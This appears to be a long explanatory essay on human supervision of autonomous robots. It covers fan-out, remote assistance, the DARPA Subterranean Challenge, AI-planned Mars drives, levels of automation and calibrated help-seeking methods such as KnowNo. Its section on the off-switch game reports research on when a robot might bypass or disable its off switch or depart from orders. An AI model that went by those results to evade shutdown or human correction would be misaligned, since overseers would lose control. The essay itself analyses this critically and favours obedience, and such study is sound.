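Waymo's remote assistance workers respond to requests from the car, which can reject their advice. They don't watch it continuously, and Waymo doesn't rely on them to prevent collisions. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that only a special response team can move a vehicle, and only once it has stopped. This avoids rushed remote takeovers, but the car has to handle every emergency itself.

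### How many robots can one person supervise?

A fire service that can buy several robots may want one firefighter to run all of them. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work without anyone's attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to check the robot and give it new instructions. The two times give an estimate of how many robots one person can run, known as fan-out:

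number of robots = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose each robot can search alone for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of a supervisor's attention. Each robot takes up a sixth of her time, so she can run six. If a better tablet display cut the interaction time to 5 seconds, she could run 11. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) treats both the interface design and the robot's autonomy as determining how much time a person has for other robots.

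In experiments, the number of robots one person can control at once has been fairly low. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) estimated this number, the fan-out, at 2.30 for robots that could plan and 1.66 for robots that could not. By the formula, a robot that planned took up 43 per cent of a person's attention instead of 60 per cent, so one person could run two robots instead of one. *Fan-out* used a similar formula. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), the benefit of adding robots in Olsen and Wood's simulated search levelled off at about eight.

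Even these estimates may be too high. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) argue that the concept of neglect time conflates how long a robot can manage alone with how long its supervisor thinks it can. In their tests, the two most common models both overestimated how many robots people could run. The robot's ability limits how many robots a supervisor can run, and the more she misjudges that ability, the further below the limit she falls.

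A supervisor who undertrusts the invented robots and checks each one after 20 seconds can run only three. One who overtrusts them might leave each alone for 90 seconds and run ten. But each robot then stands idle for 40 seconds out of every 100, so the ten do only as much work as six would with no idle time. If the robots keep going when they need help instead of stopping, the delay could be dangerous.

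The formula also assumes that robots need attention one after another, but two may need it at once. If the supervisor is giving one robot its 10 seconds of instructions when another heads for the shaft, the second may have to wait up to 10 seconds before the 7-second takeover begins. She would then be too late at either speed. So even if a fan-out of six means she can keep six robots busy, she may not be able to keep them all out of shafts.

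Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time in February 2026. The commentary site Human Progress puts its fleet at about 3,000 vehicles, or 43 per assistant, while Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles. Human Progress reasonably takes Waymo's ratio as evidence that the cars handle most situations alone. But Waymo can only staff at this ratio because the assistants don't have to intervene within seconds, and some of the cars are presumably parked.

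### Underground, where the link breaks

The DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US military's research agency, tested robots where the radio link may fail. Teams sent robots into unknown underground courses to find objects and report each object's location to within 5 metres. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson et al., 2022) describes the rules and the final, held in a Kentucky cavern in September 2021. The deciding run lasted 60 minutes.

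In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, only one person per team, the Human Supervisor, could communicate with the robots once they had entered the course. According to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), the organisers wanted to keep human intervention low and push teams to build more autonomous robots. In earlier rounds, the CERBERUS supervisor used different computers for different robots. For the final, which CERBERUS won, the team combined them into one computer.

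*CERBERUS* (2022), which covers the earlier rounds, describes a screen with a map and compressed pictures from the robots. The supervisor, whose main job was not driving, used it to report objects and to approve or discard those the robots had detected on their own. These decisions can wait a minute if the link is poor, unlike steering around a hole.

Some teams tried to extend the link by having robots drop small radio relays behind them. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) describes the Australian team CSIRO Data61's plan for a chain of relays leading back to the base. In the urban round, some of its robots carried five relays each, but they dropped only a few. Most data reached the base through the robots' own radios or when the robots returned. So some robots evidently kept working out of contact, and the supervisor found out only later what they had done.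 If such a robot gets stuck, the team loses both the robot and its findings.

*System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021) describes a second, slower link with a longer range, which the operator could use to call back robots that had left the range of the main network. A command to return needs much less capacity than live video. A fire crew could use a similar link to recall its robot after the picture froze, although the supervisor would have to give the order without seeing what was in the robot's way.

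The human's contribution is hard to judge from the scores. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) reports that Team MARBLE's robots and supervisor together scored 18 objects in the final. The supervisor intervened manually five times, and seven of the objects counted because of pictures from the robots' cameras. But the radio worked better than the team had expected, and some of those interventions might have been impossible in a mine after an explosion. The competition also put no trapped miners at risk, so a team could accept more mistakes from a robot out of contact than a rescue service could.

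### Mars

The radio link to Mars works, but it is far too slow for a person on Earth to take control in time. Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres away, according to *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). At the speed of light, a radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes to travel that far. The delay grows when the planets are further apart, and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives it as about 20 minutes.

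NASA's Perseverance rover moves slowly, but not slowly enough to make up for the signal delay between Mars and Earth. On 10 December 2025, it drove 246 metres in two and a half hours, an average of less than 3 centimetres per second. If a picture takes 12.5 minutes to reach Earth and a command takes as long to return, a rover moving at that speed will travel about 40 metres before the command arrives, even if the person on Earth reacts instantly.

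Engineers therefore check a drive before they send it. Human planners normally study images of the terrain and set waypoints, fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. For the drives of 8 and 10 December, Anthropic's AI model Claude did this instead, working from the same images and data that human planners use. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) announced them as the first AI-planned drives on another world in *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, published on 30 January 2026.

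Particle.news' *NASA Publishes Details After Perseverance Completes First AI-Planned Drives on Mars* reports that before sending the AI's plan to the rover, engineers ran the commands on a virtual replica and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the measurements that describe the rover's condition. The rover still made some choices of its own during the drive. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes a tool that shows planners afterwards why it took one path over another.

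The AI replaced human planners on Earth, which didn't change anyone's ability to take control during a drive. If the rover had started to slip, nobody could have stopped it in time, whether a person or the AI had set the waypoints. Two successful drives are also too few to show how often such a plan would be wrong. Checking a plan on virtual terrain beforehand may miss hazards that the images don't show, such as a patch of loose sand.

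The fire crew at the printing works has no time for a simulation like this, and it knows less about the inside of the building than NASA knows about its route. But if the crew has a floor plan that shows the shaft, the supervisor can check the robot's planned route against it before the robot goes in, when she has minutes rather than 6 seconds to correct a mistake.

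## Which decisions should the robot make, and which the person?

Before the search starts, the crew can agree on the route and on who picks the next room, who declares a room empty and who may close a valve. The robot can also share such a decision with the supervisor by making a suggestion, waiting for approval, or acting and reporting afterwards.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten such arrangements, known as levels of automation. They were reviewing the remote control of undersea vehicles, at a time when no machine could do an unfamiliar underwater job alone. Later writers usually condense their three-page table to ten lines. Applied to the choice of the next room, the levels look like this:

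| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The supervisor chooses without help |
| 2 | The robot lists every room it could search |
| 3 | The robot narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | The robot recommends one room |
| 5 | The robot recommends one and goes there if she approves |
| 6 | The robot goes there unless she objects within a set time |
| 7 | The robot goes there, then tells her |
| 8 | The robot goes there and tells her only if she asks |
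| 9 | The robot goes there and its software decides whether to tell her |
| 10 | The robot chooses and acts alone, ignoring her |

The supervisor is in the loop up to level 5. She is on the loop at level 6, and at level 7 if she can still call the robot back. Above that, she has little or no part in the decision.

The difference between levels 5 and 6 is especially important when the radio fails. At level 5 the robot needs the supervisor's approval, so it would stay waiting at the door. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the supervisor objects, so it would carry out a plan that the supervisor never saw. An engineer can prevent this by having the robot check that the radio link works before it treats silence as consent.

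### A level for each stage of a task

A single level is too crude for a task with several parts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Designers choose a level for each stage. For the invented gas-leak search, they might choose these:

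| Stage | Example | Level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Driving to a room, measuring gas and filming | High: the robot works alone and sends the results |
| Analysing | Drawing a gas map and marking shapes that could be people | Medium: the supervisor can check the marks against the full video |
| Deciding | Declaring the room empty | Low: the robot may suggest an answer, but she gives it |
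| Acting | Closing a gas valve | Medium: the robot closes it after she approves |

Designers choose the levels of automation by first considering how they would affect the person's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. They then consider how reliable the automation is, how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be, and how easily the system works with other systems.

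These criteria can conflict. If the robot sends only the clips in which its software detects movement, the supervisor has less to watch, but the robot may leave out the only clip of an unconscious person, who doesn't move. The supervisor would still declare the room empty herself, but the robot would have largely made that decision by choosing which clips she saw. A low level of automation at the deciding stage therefore gives her little control if the level at the analysing stage is too high.

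### Dividing a task changes it

Some critics object that a task changes when a machine takes over part of it. A supervisor who steers the robot herself searches each room as she goes. If the robot searches and marks possible people, her job becomes finding mistakes in its marks. To do that well, she has to know what the software tends to overlook, which never mattered when she was steering.

Another objection is that a single scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. A robot that keeps its own balance on rubble and holds its camera steady is more automated than one that doesn't, but it gives the supervisor more control over what she sees.

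Researchers also dispute the evidence. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, a journal opened a special issue on the subject with a critical paper by David Kaber of North Carolina State University. In response, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that the existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that predictions often don't match what happens in practice. They want researchers to spend less time on artificial laboratory tasks and more on the problems faced by people who design real workplaces.

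The 2000 model partly answers the first objection. Parasuraman and colleagues didn't assume that the person's share of the work stays the same. They wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and they made its effects on people their main criterion. But designers who consider workload and awareness can still predict them wrongly. The levels are a useful list of options, but a fire service would have to test its choice with real crews to see how they behave.

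### Comparing the costs

One way to choose between the robot and the person is to estimate the expected harm of letting each decide. The expected harm from a mistake is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. To use invented numbers, a 6 per cent chance of a mistake that does 100 units of harm gives an expected harm of 6 units.

| Decision or task | Robot | Person | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
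| Entering a room | Error 6 | Error 2 + exposure to gas 5 = 7 | Send the robot |
| Declaring the room empty from the robot's video | Error 6 | Error 2 + delay 1 = 3 | Ask the person |

The person makes fewer serious mistakes in both cases. The robot is the better choice to enter the room only because it keeps a firefighter from being exposed to gas.

The result can change with the stakes. Suppose a child may be in the building, which doubles the harm of a mistake. The total harm from sending the robot rises to 12, while the total from sending the firefighter rises only to 4 + 5 = 9, so sending the firefighter is now better.

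The comparison also treats the two rows as independent, and the critics are right to object to this. A firefighter who enters the room can look behind the machines himself, so his figure for judging whether it is empty might be only 1. His total for both jobs would then be 7 + 1 = 8, whereas the total for sending the robot and asking the supervisor is 6 + 3 = 9. Choosing the lower figure in each row therefore gives the worse plan overall.

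Delay and risk to a firefighter are measured in different units, so someone has to decide how many minutes of delay are as bad as a given risk, even with better data on the robot's accuracy.

### When it pays to ask

A designer can also let the robot work out case by case whether to ask. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when a robot that could bypass its off switch would do better to let a person decide. They were concerned that a machine built to achieve a goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal when it's off.

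In their game, the robot has three options. It can act without giving the person a chance to stop it, announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but, unlike the person, is uncertain what that is.

Suppose the invented robot finds an unlabelled valve. Closing it is worth +10 if it feeds the leak and −20 if it supplies the ventilation. The robot puts the probability of the first at 0.7 and of the second at 0.3. If it closes the valve without asking, the average result is

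0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

If it waits for a supervisor who always judges correctly, she lets it close the right valve and stops it from closing the wrong one:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Asking gains 6 units, which is the expected harm that she prevents (0.3 × 20). If she judges perfectly and waiting loses nothing, asking is never worse than acting, because she prevents the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones. Asking is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

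Real supervisors make mistakes. If she errs at rate e, she blocks a good action with probability e and allows a bad one with the same probability. Asking is then worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

This is more than 1 when e is below 6/13, or about 46 per cent. If waiting loses 4 units, perhaps because gas keeps building up, asking is worth 3 − 13e, and the limit on e drops to 2/13, or about 15 per cent.

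| Supervisor's error rate | Acting without asking | Asking | Asking when waiting costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 10% | 1 | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 1 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | −3.5 |

So even a mediocre judge is worth asking if the answer comes quickly, but a slow answer has to come from a good one.

The kind of error also matters. A supervisor with automation bias might approve everything, in which case her approval would prevent no harm, even though she was formally in the loop. Asking her would be worth 1, the same as not asking, and any delay would make asking the worse choice.

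Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the child is a poor judge of its driving.

The robot's confidence also has to be accurate. Suppose it wrongly puts the probability that the valve feeds the leak at 0.99 instead of 0.7. It would then calculate that acting is worth 9.7 and asking a perfect supervisor is worth 9.9. It would therefore bypass any supervisor who errs more than about 2 per cent of the time, even though one who errs far more often would still be worth asking. A robot with too little confidence would hold up work that it could safely do. Whether a robot can measure its own uncertainty well enough is a separate question.

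#### Objections to the off-switch result

The calculation assumes that the robot and the person have the same goal, that they face a single decision, and that the robot can learn what the person wants only by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might do better to disable the switch, learn more and then decide.

They also assume that people err mostly when little is at stake, and that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic. It extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and finds that five statistics are enough to determine the robot's choice.

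The most relevant objection for a search robot is that it may know things the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that a robot can then do better by sometimes acting without asking, even if the person is perfectly rational. In their example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether her operating system is old or new, and only the assistant knows which system the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and doing nothing is worth 0.

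| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on the old system, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on the new one, where it is worth +2. The average over all four cases is then 1. The assistant can do better by running code for the old system at once and asking only about code for the new one. The user again agrees only if she has the new system, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. This plan accepts a loss of 1 in one case to avoid missing a gain of 3 in another.

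If one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the side that receives the information can make every decision without any loss. With a good radio link, the robot at the printing works could come close to this by sending its readings and video to the supervisor. After the radio fails, each knows things that the other doesn't.

Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information can reduce how often the robot should ask. The extra information never lowers the best result the two can achieve together. A fire service that adds a second camera could therefore improve the search and still find that the best plan has the robot acting without approval more often. If the service has other reasons to keep the supervisor involved, it has to require approval explicitly.

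People may also give orders that don't serve their own aims. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show that if a person isn't perfectly rational, a robot that infers what she wants can always do better than one that follows her orders literally. But the robot's performance suffers if its model of her is wrong, for instance because it leaves out something she cares about. They suggest that robots might sometimes depart from orders but should err on the side of obedience. That caution seems right for a gas leak, where the robot may have no way of knowing that another crew has just told the supervisor about a second leak.

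Most search robots cannot disable their own stop button, but the calculation still helps an engineer decide where the robot should pause for approval.

### Whom to rescue first

The supervisor could check whether a valve feeds the leak. Other decisions depend on values as well as facts. In another invented case, the robot finds two injured people at opposite ends of the printing works, and the crew can reach only one quickly. One has worse injuries, but the other was hurt while going back to help a colleague.

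Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, tested whether language models could make such choices the way a particular person would. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 scenarios about medical triage, which means deciding whom to treat first when resources are short. Each scenario offered options that reflected a high or low value of one of six attributes:

- following protocol even when an exception seems sensible
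- fairness, or treating people alike regardless of status or group
- avoiding risk
- continuing to care for current patients instead of switching to new ones
- moral desert, or favouring people who behaved well
- utilitarianism, or doing the most good for the group

The team then instructed the models to decide like someone with a high or low value of an attribute. To make the results more stable, it asked for five answers under each instruction. When a model chose an option under the opposite instruction, that counted against the option. The best model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, picked the intended option 83 per cent of the time for high values and 86 per cent for low ones.

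Without instructions, the models averaged about 50 per cent. A model can score about half without guessing if it ignores the target, because it will match when the target is high and miss when the target is low, or the reverse.

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) uses the same scenarios to show how much the choice of attribute matters. In one, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief has the worse injuries. Without instructions, a model treated the thief first. When told to value moral desert, it treated the other person first because of their greater "moral merit". Across all six attributes, four general-purpose models with instructions averaged between 66 and 75 per cent, and the largest did no better than the smallest. A specialised model that rates how each option bears on a value reached 83 per cent.

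Newer models have long overtaken the ones in both studies, so these scores are weak evidence of what a current system could do. The scoring method is a more lasting limitation, because the scenario writers decided which option matched each attribute and meant the match to be obvious. The studies therefore measure whether a model can follow a description of someone's values, which is easier than predicting what an experienced medic would do in a confusing situation.

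Some evidence suggests that people want machines that decide as they do. In *Position*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked 150 people in the US to choose between equally accurate AI systems for 16 kinds of task. For five of them, including medical allocation, moral dilemmas and military targeting, a clear majority preferred a system designed to reason like a thoughtful person. The paper also cites research in which military triage experts were more likely to delegate to an AI if they thought it made medical decisions the way they would.

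But a supervisor may be willing to delegate when she shouldn't. A machine that shares her values may also share her blind spots, and she may overtrust it because its choices feel familiar. Keswani and colleagues also warn that the reasons an AI gives often differ from the process that produced its answer, so she could approve of the reasons when the decision had a different basis.

Webb and Hunt argue instead that people should keep making such choices. They doubt that engineers can program a robot before a mission with values that will fit the situations it meets. If a robot has to choose between watching a building and helping a civilian get out, they would have it pass the decision to a human teammate.

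Their position is more convincing while the link works, because the supervisor can consider details that six attributes leave out, and everyone knows whose decision it was. If the link is down, waiting for an answer is also a choice, because it delays help for both injured people. The fire service could reduce this problem by setting a rule beforehand, for example that the robot stays with the first person it finds and marks the position of any others. People would still make the value judgement, but without knowing who would be in the building.

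### Moving authority during a mission

The best way to divide decisions between the robot and the supervisor may change during a search, which is the argument for variable autonomy. The robot might drive itself through an empty corridor, hand control to the supervisor in a room full of debris, and take it back on the other side.

Such a handover can cause confusion if nobody knows what triggers it. Webb and Hunt propose that before the mission, teams write a Concept of Operations, a plan that states what each person and robot may do and when authority will move between them. If the robot will start the handover itself, the plan should give thresholds that the robot's software can measure.

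They base the level of autonomy on how much people trust the robot and how much is at stake morally. A slow rover that people trust could map an empty building on its own. An unreliable drone near civilians would have to switch to less autonomy, either because a person steps in or because the drone hands back control. Even a robot that people trust may have to hand over control if the situation becomes morally sensitive, because such a decision calls for more trust than a robot can earn.

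The plan would also cover what the robot reports, when it must signal uncertainty, which actions are off limits, and who is responsible for what. If something goes wrong, investigators can use it to tell whether the equipment failed, someone stepped outside their role, or the plan was poor. Crews that meet an unfamiliar robot in an emergency have little time to write a plan, so Webb and Hunt suggest standard plans for each field, such as the emergency services.

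A plan for the printing works might include these invented triggers:

| What happens | Who decides next |
|---|---|
| The corridor is clear and matches the floor plan | The robot chooses its own path |
| The robot makes no progress for 20 seconds | The supervisor drives |
| Two gas sensors disagree | The robot stops, and the supervisor decides whether to continue |
| The camera shows a person | The supervisor decides what the robot does next |

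Webb and Hunt offer this as a framework and have not tested whether it makes missions safer. Using trust as a trigger is also risky because if the supervisor overtrusts a robot with a faulty sensor, her high trust would count in favour of leaving it alone just when she should step in. They propose warnings to reduce excessive trust, but those only help if someone or something has noticed the fault. A trigger based on the robot's measured performance would be safer than one based on how much people trust it.

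Each trigger that passes control to the supervisor also requires a working link and enough time for her to take over. In the third row, the robot stops first, so she can take as long as she needs.

### Building a robot for someone who chooses when to use it

So far, the crew or the engineer has decided when the robot acts alone. Often the person using it decides, and this changes which robot is best. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies machines to which a person can hand a decision without reviewing the result. The person and the machine each see only part of the situation. The person hands over the decision if the machine usually does better than she would in situations that look the same to her.

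An invented example shows why the most accurate machine may not be the most useful. A robot can run a fan to clear gas from a room, and someone has to decide for how long. The supervisor knows whether the room is an office or a machine hall but not how much gas it contains. The robot can measure the gas but cannot tell the rooms apart. The four situations are equally common, and the correct times are:

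| | Little gas | Much gas |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Machine hall | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |

The penalty for a mistake is the square of the error in minutes, as in the model by Greenwood and colleagues. On her own, the supervisor would choose 20 minutes for halls, which is always right, and 6 minutes for offices, which is always wrong by 4 minutes, a penalty of 16.

To make the robot do as well as possible by itself, an engineer would set it to the average time for each gas level, which is 11 minutes for little gas and 15 for a lot. Its errors in each kind of room would then be 9 and 5 minutes, giving an average squared error of 53. The supervisor does better than that in both kinds of room, so she never uses the robot.

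Now suppose the engineer sets the robot to 2 and 10 minutes. It performs perfectly in offices but very poorly in halls, and its average cost when working alone doubles to 106. But the supervisor uses it only in offices and handles the halls herself, so together they make no mistakes.

| Robot | Average cost by itself | Average cost with the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Best by itself (11 or 15 minutes) | 53 | 8 |
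| Built for offices (2 or 10 minutes) | 106 | 0 |

Greenwood and colleagues prove that the machine best suited to delegation can outperform the best stand-alone machine by an arbitrarily large margin when each works with a person. In their example, users never let a flight-booking agent book business trips, so its designer could focus on improving it for personal travel.

Finding the best delegate is hard in general, because the designer must work out which combination of situations the machine should handle, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. Efficient methods exist for some cases, such as when the person or the machine observes only a few features. Designers can also release a machine, see where people use it, improve it for those situations and repeat. This approach often worked quite well in simulations, but it doesn't always lead to the best design. It would fail with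 the fan, because the supervisor never uses the first version, so the engineer learns nothing about where a better one would help.

The result depends on the supervisor knowing where the robot performs well. If she overtrusts the office version and uses it in the machine halls too, the average cost is 106, twice what it would be with the robot that performs best on its own. A fire service that buys a specialised robot therefore has to make sure that every supervisor knows which rooms it is for, including supervisors from other brigades who borrow it.

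## Can a robot tell when it should ask for help?

A supervisor who borrows a robot may not know which rooms it handles badly, so it would help if the robot could recognise them itself. Some robots now plan with a language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text. The model can assign a probability to each possible answer. The robot could then act when the probability is high and ask for help when it is low, but this works only if the probability is accurate.

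A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) defines a calibrated robot as one that, for example, completes 80 per cent of the tasks for which it reports 80 per cent confidence. Many models are not calibrated. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 chose a robot's next step from a list and favoured the options labelled D and E over A and B. Its confidence therefore depended partly on the order of the list. Language models can also be confidently wrong, so a robot at the printing works might report 95 per cent confidence in a door that leads to the wrong room.

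### Turning confidence into a rule for asking

Ren's team, from Princeton University and Google DeepMind, built a system called KnowNo that doesn't need the model's confidence to be calibrated. It uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to find out from past tasks how low the model's confidence in the right action tends to be.

In each situation, the language model writes four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. To prepare the system, people mark the right option in a collection of past tasks. Each task's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave the right option, so a high score means the model rated that option unlikely.

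In an invented example, the fire service has records of 99 past tasks and tolerates errors in 10 per cent of new ones. It sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

(99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90

Suppose this 90th smallest score is 0.75. On a new task, the robot treats every action with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 as plausible. It acts if exactly one action is plausible and otherwise asks for help.

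| Left door | Right door | Turn back | Plausible actions | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | Left door, right door | Asks the supervisor |
| 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 | Left door | Takes the left door |

If the new task resembles the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being one of the 90 smallest. In that case, the score is at most 0.75, so the model's confidence in the right action is at least 0.25. The right action is therefore among the plausible ones at least 90 per cent of the time, even if the model is badly calibrated.

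A poor model makes the robot ask for help more often. If the 90th smallest score had been 0.90, any action with a confidence of 0.10 or more would count as plausible, and the robot would ask in both rows of the table. When Ren and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on a set of kitchen tasks, it still met the target for choosing the right plan, but it needed help with 86 per cent of the tasks, compared with 67 per cent for a Google model.

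The number of past tasks limits how low the tolerated error rate can be. With 99 tasks, an error rate of 1 per cent requires using the highest score among them, and at any lower rate the robot would have to ask for help every time. To promise an error rate of one in 1,000, the fire service would need at least 999 comparable tasks, which it might never collect.

The 90 per cent is also an average over all the sets of 99 tasks that the service might have recorded. For any particular set, the true figure will typically be within about 3 percentage points of 90. KnowNo used 400 past tasks and a more cautious threshold, which gave a 99 per cent chance that the target would hold for its own set. For tasks with several steps, it scored each past task by the step where the model assigned the lowest confidence to the right action, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

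### What KnowNo achieved

KnowNo's results are now mainly of historical interest because language models have improved so much since 2023. A simulated robot arm moved blocks and bowls according to vague instructions, such as to move "a few" blocks. The target was 85 per cent success, and KnowNo came closest to it overall.

The team compared it with several other methods. One, called Simple Set, used the model's confidence without adjustment and added options to the plausible set until their combined probability reached the target. Another asked the model whether it was certain, which gave the user no way to set a success rate. A third ran the model 20 times with different examples in its instructions. This sometimes worked well, but it took 20 times as much computing, and in some situations the model never chose the right option in 20 runs.

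Ren and colleagues also tested KnowNo on real robots. One sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, and another handled objects in an office kitchen.

| | Food: tasks completed | Food: steps with a question | Kitchen: tasks completed | Kitchen: tasks with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 76% | 67% |
| Simple Set | 72% | 72% | 75% | 81% |
| Never asking | 38% | 0% | 51% | 0% |

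The team had adjusted Simple Set so that it planned as accurately as KnowNo, so KnowNo's advantage was that it asked fewer questions. Even so, the food-sorting robot needed help at least once in 92 per cent of its tasks, which would keep a supervisor busy.

In the kitchen, the target was again 85 per cent. KnowNo chose the right plan in 87 per cent of tasks, but the robot completed only 76 per cent because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee covers the choice of an action and assumes the robot can perform it, so a robot at the printing works could choose the right door with justified confidence and still get stuck on the threshold.

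### Robots that turn pictures into movements

Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movement commands directly. The model doesn't produce a short list of possible next steps in words, so the robot can't count the plausible ones to decide when to ask for help. The model's probabilities also refer to the robot's next small movement, but the supervisor wants to know whether the robot will complete the task.

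Zollo and Zemel tested whether a robot's confidence in its movements can predict whether it will complete its task. They ran four vision-language-action (VLA) models on simulated household tasks and treated a model's average confidence in its chosen movement as a forecast of success. With the model they studied most closely, these forecasts became more accurate until about halfway through a task, then levelled off or got worse. They may get worse because a robot can be confident about its next movement even when the task has already gone wrong. For example, a robot that has dropped its gas sensor down a shaft may still be confident about how to close its gripper.

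Averaging a robot's confidence over 20 rewordings of the same instruction reduced one measure of calibration error by up to about 40 per cent. *VLAConf* (2026) proposes estimating separately how familiar a situation looks, based on past successes, and how likely the robot is to succeed, calibrated using actual outcomes. This distinction would matter in a building where a familiar-looking corridor has a weakened floor.

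#### Learning when help is needed

Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, trained a small program to predict from a VLA model's uncertainty whether the robot needed help at each step. The program uses how the uncertainty changes across the string of numbers that encodes each movement, instead of reducing it to a single score. They compared it with conformal prediction on a robot arm in a toy kitchen, using steps that a person had labelled as needing help or not.

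Conformal prediction was set to miss at most 20 per cent of the steps that needed help, and it missed about 18 per cent. But only about a third of its requests were necessary. The 20 per cent limit applied only to missed steps, so the method could meet it while making many needless requests. The trained program missed about 22 per cent, but 80 per cent of its requests were necessary.

The drawback of the trained program is that an expert had to label every step. When the team trained it only on whether each whole attempt had succeeded, it caught fewer than a fifth of the steps that needed help.

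#### Asking for the right kind of help

A robot may be uncertain because the instruction is vague or because it can't do the job, and these call for different kinds of help. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) presents a system that tells the two cases apart. It generates ten possible movements, predicts where each would lead and describes the outcomes in words. A model that understands images and text then compares the instruction with these descriptions and with a "none of the above" option, which is always included. Conformal prediction determines which options remain plausible.

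If one outcome remains, the robot acts. If several remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to steer. At the printing works, a robot told to "search the room by the stairs" would ask which room if there were two. If a shelf blocked the only door, it would ask a person to take the joystick.

The comparing model was overconfident at first. When someone told the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten movements led to the right-hand hole, the model strongly favoured that hole and did not account for the possibility that the person was left-handed. The team reduced this overconfidence by having the model list what the person might mean before it judged the movements.

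With Yuan and colleagues' method, people had to intervene in 6 per cent of the robot's steps in a task with a cup and two bins, compared with 10 per cent when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16 per cent when the robot asked whenever several versions of its control software disagreed. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as a single step, however long the answer took, which favours their method. Their control software was not a VLA model, though they expect the method to work with one.

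#### Setting a limit on failed tasks

KnowNo's guarantee did not cover failures of movement. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) cover them in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* by calibrating on whole tasks. Their system, R2-VLA, estimates at each step how far the robot's movement is likely to differ from an expert's, and it asks for help if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The team chooses the threshold by running complete tasks with many candidate thresholds and counting the failures.

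A threshold passes if the robot fails so rarely that luck is an unlikely explanation. Suppose the fire service accepts failure in 10 per cent of tasks. A robot that really failed that often would fail four or fewer of 100 tests only about 2 per cent of the time, so four failures are good evidence that its true rate is lower. The standard is stricter when there are many candidate thresholds, since one of them might pass by chance. The system picks the passing threshold with the fewest requests for help.

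The team tried this with three VLA models on four groups of simulated tasks. The robot reached its target success rate in 11 of the 12 combinations and missed the other by about one percentage point. With one of the models, it asked for help at 49 per cent of its decision points on average, and its success rate rose from 62.8 to 72.0 per cent. When it asked equally often but at random moments, the rate was 65.5 per cent, so most of the improvement came from asking at the right time.

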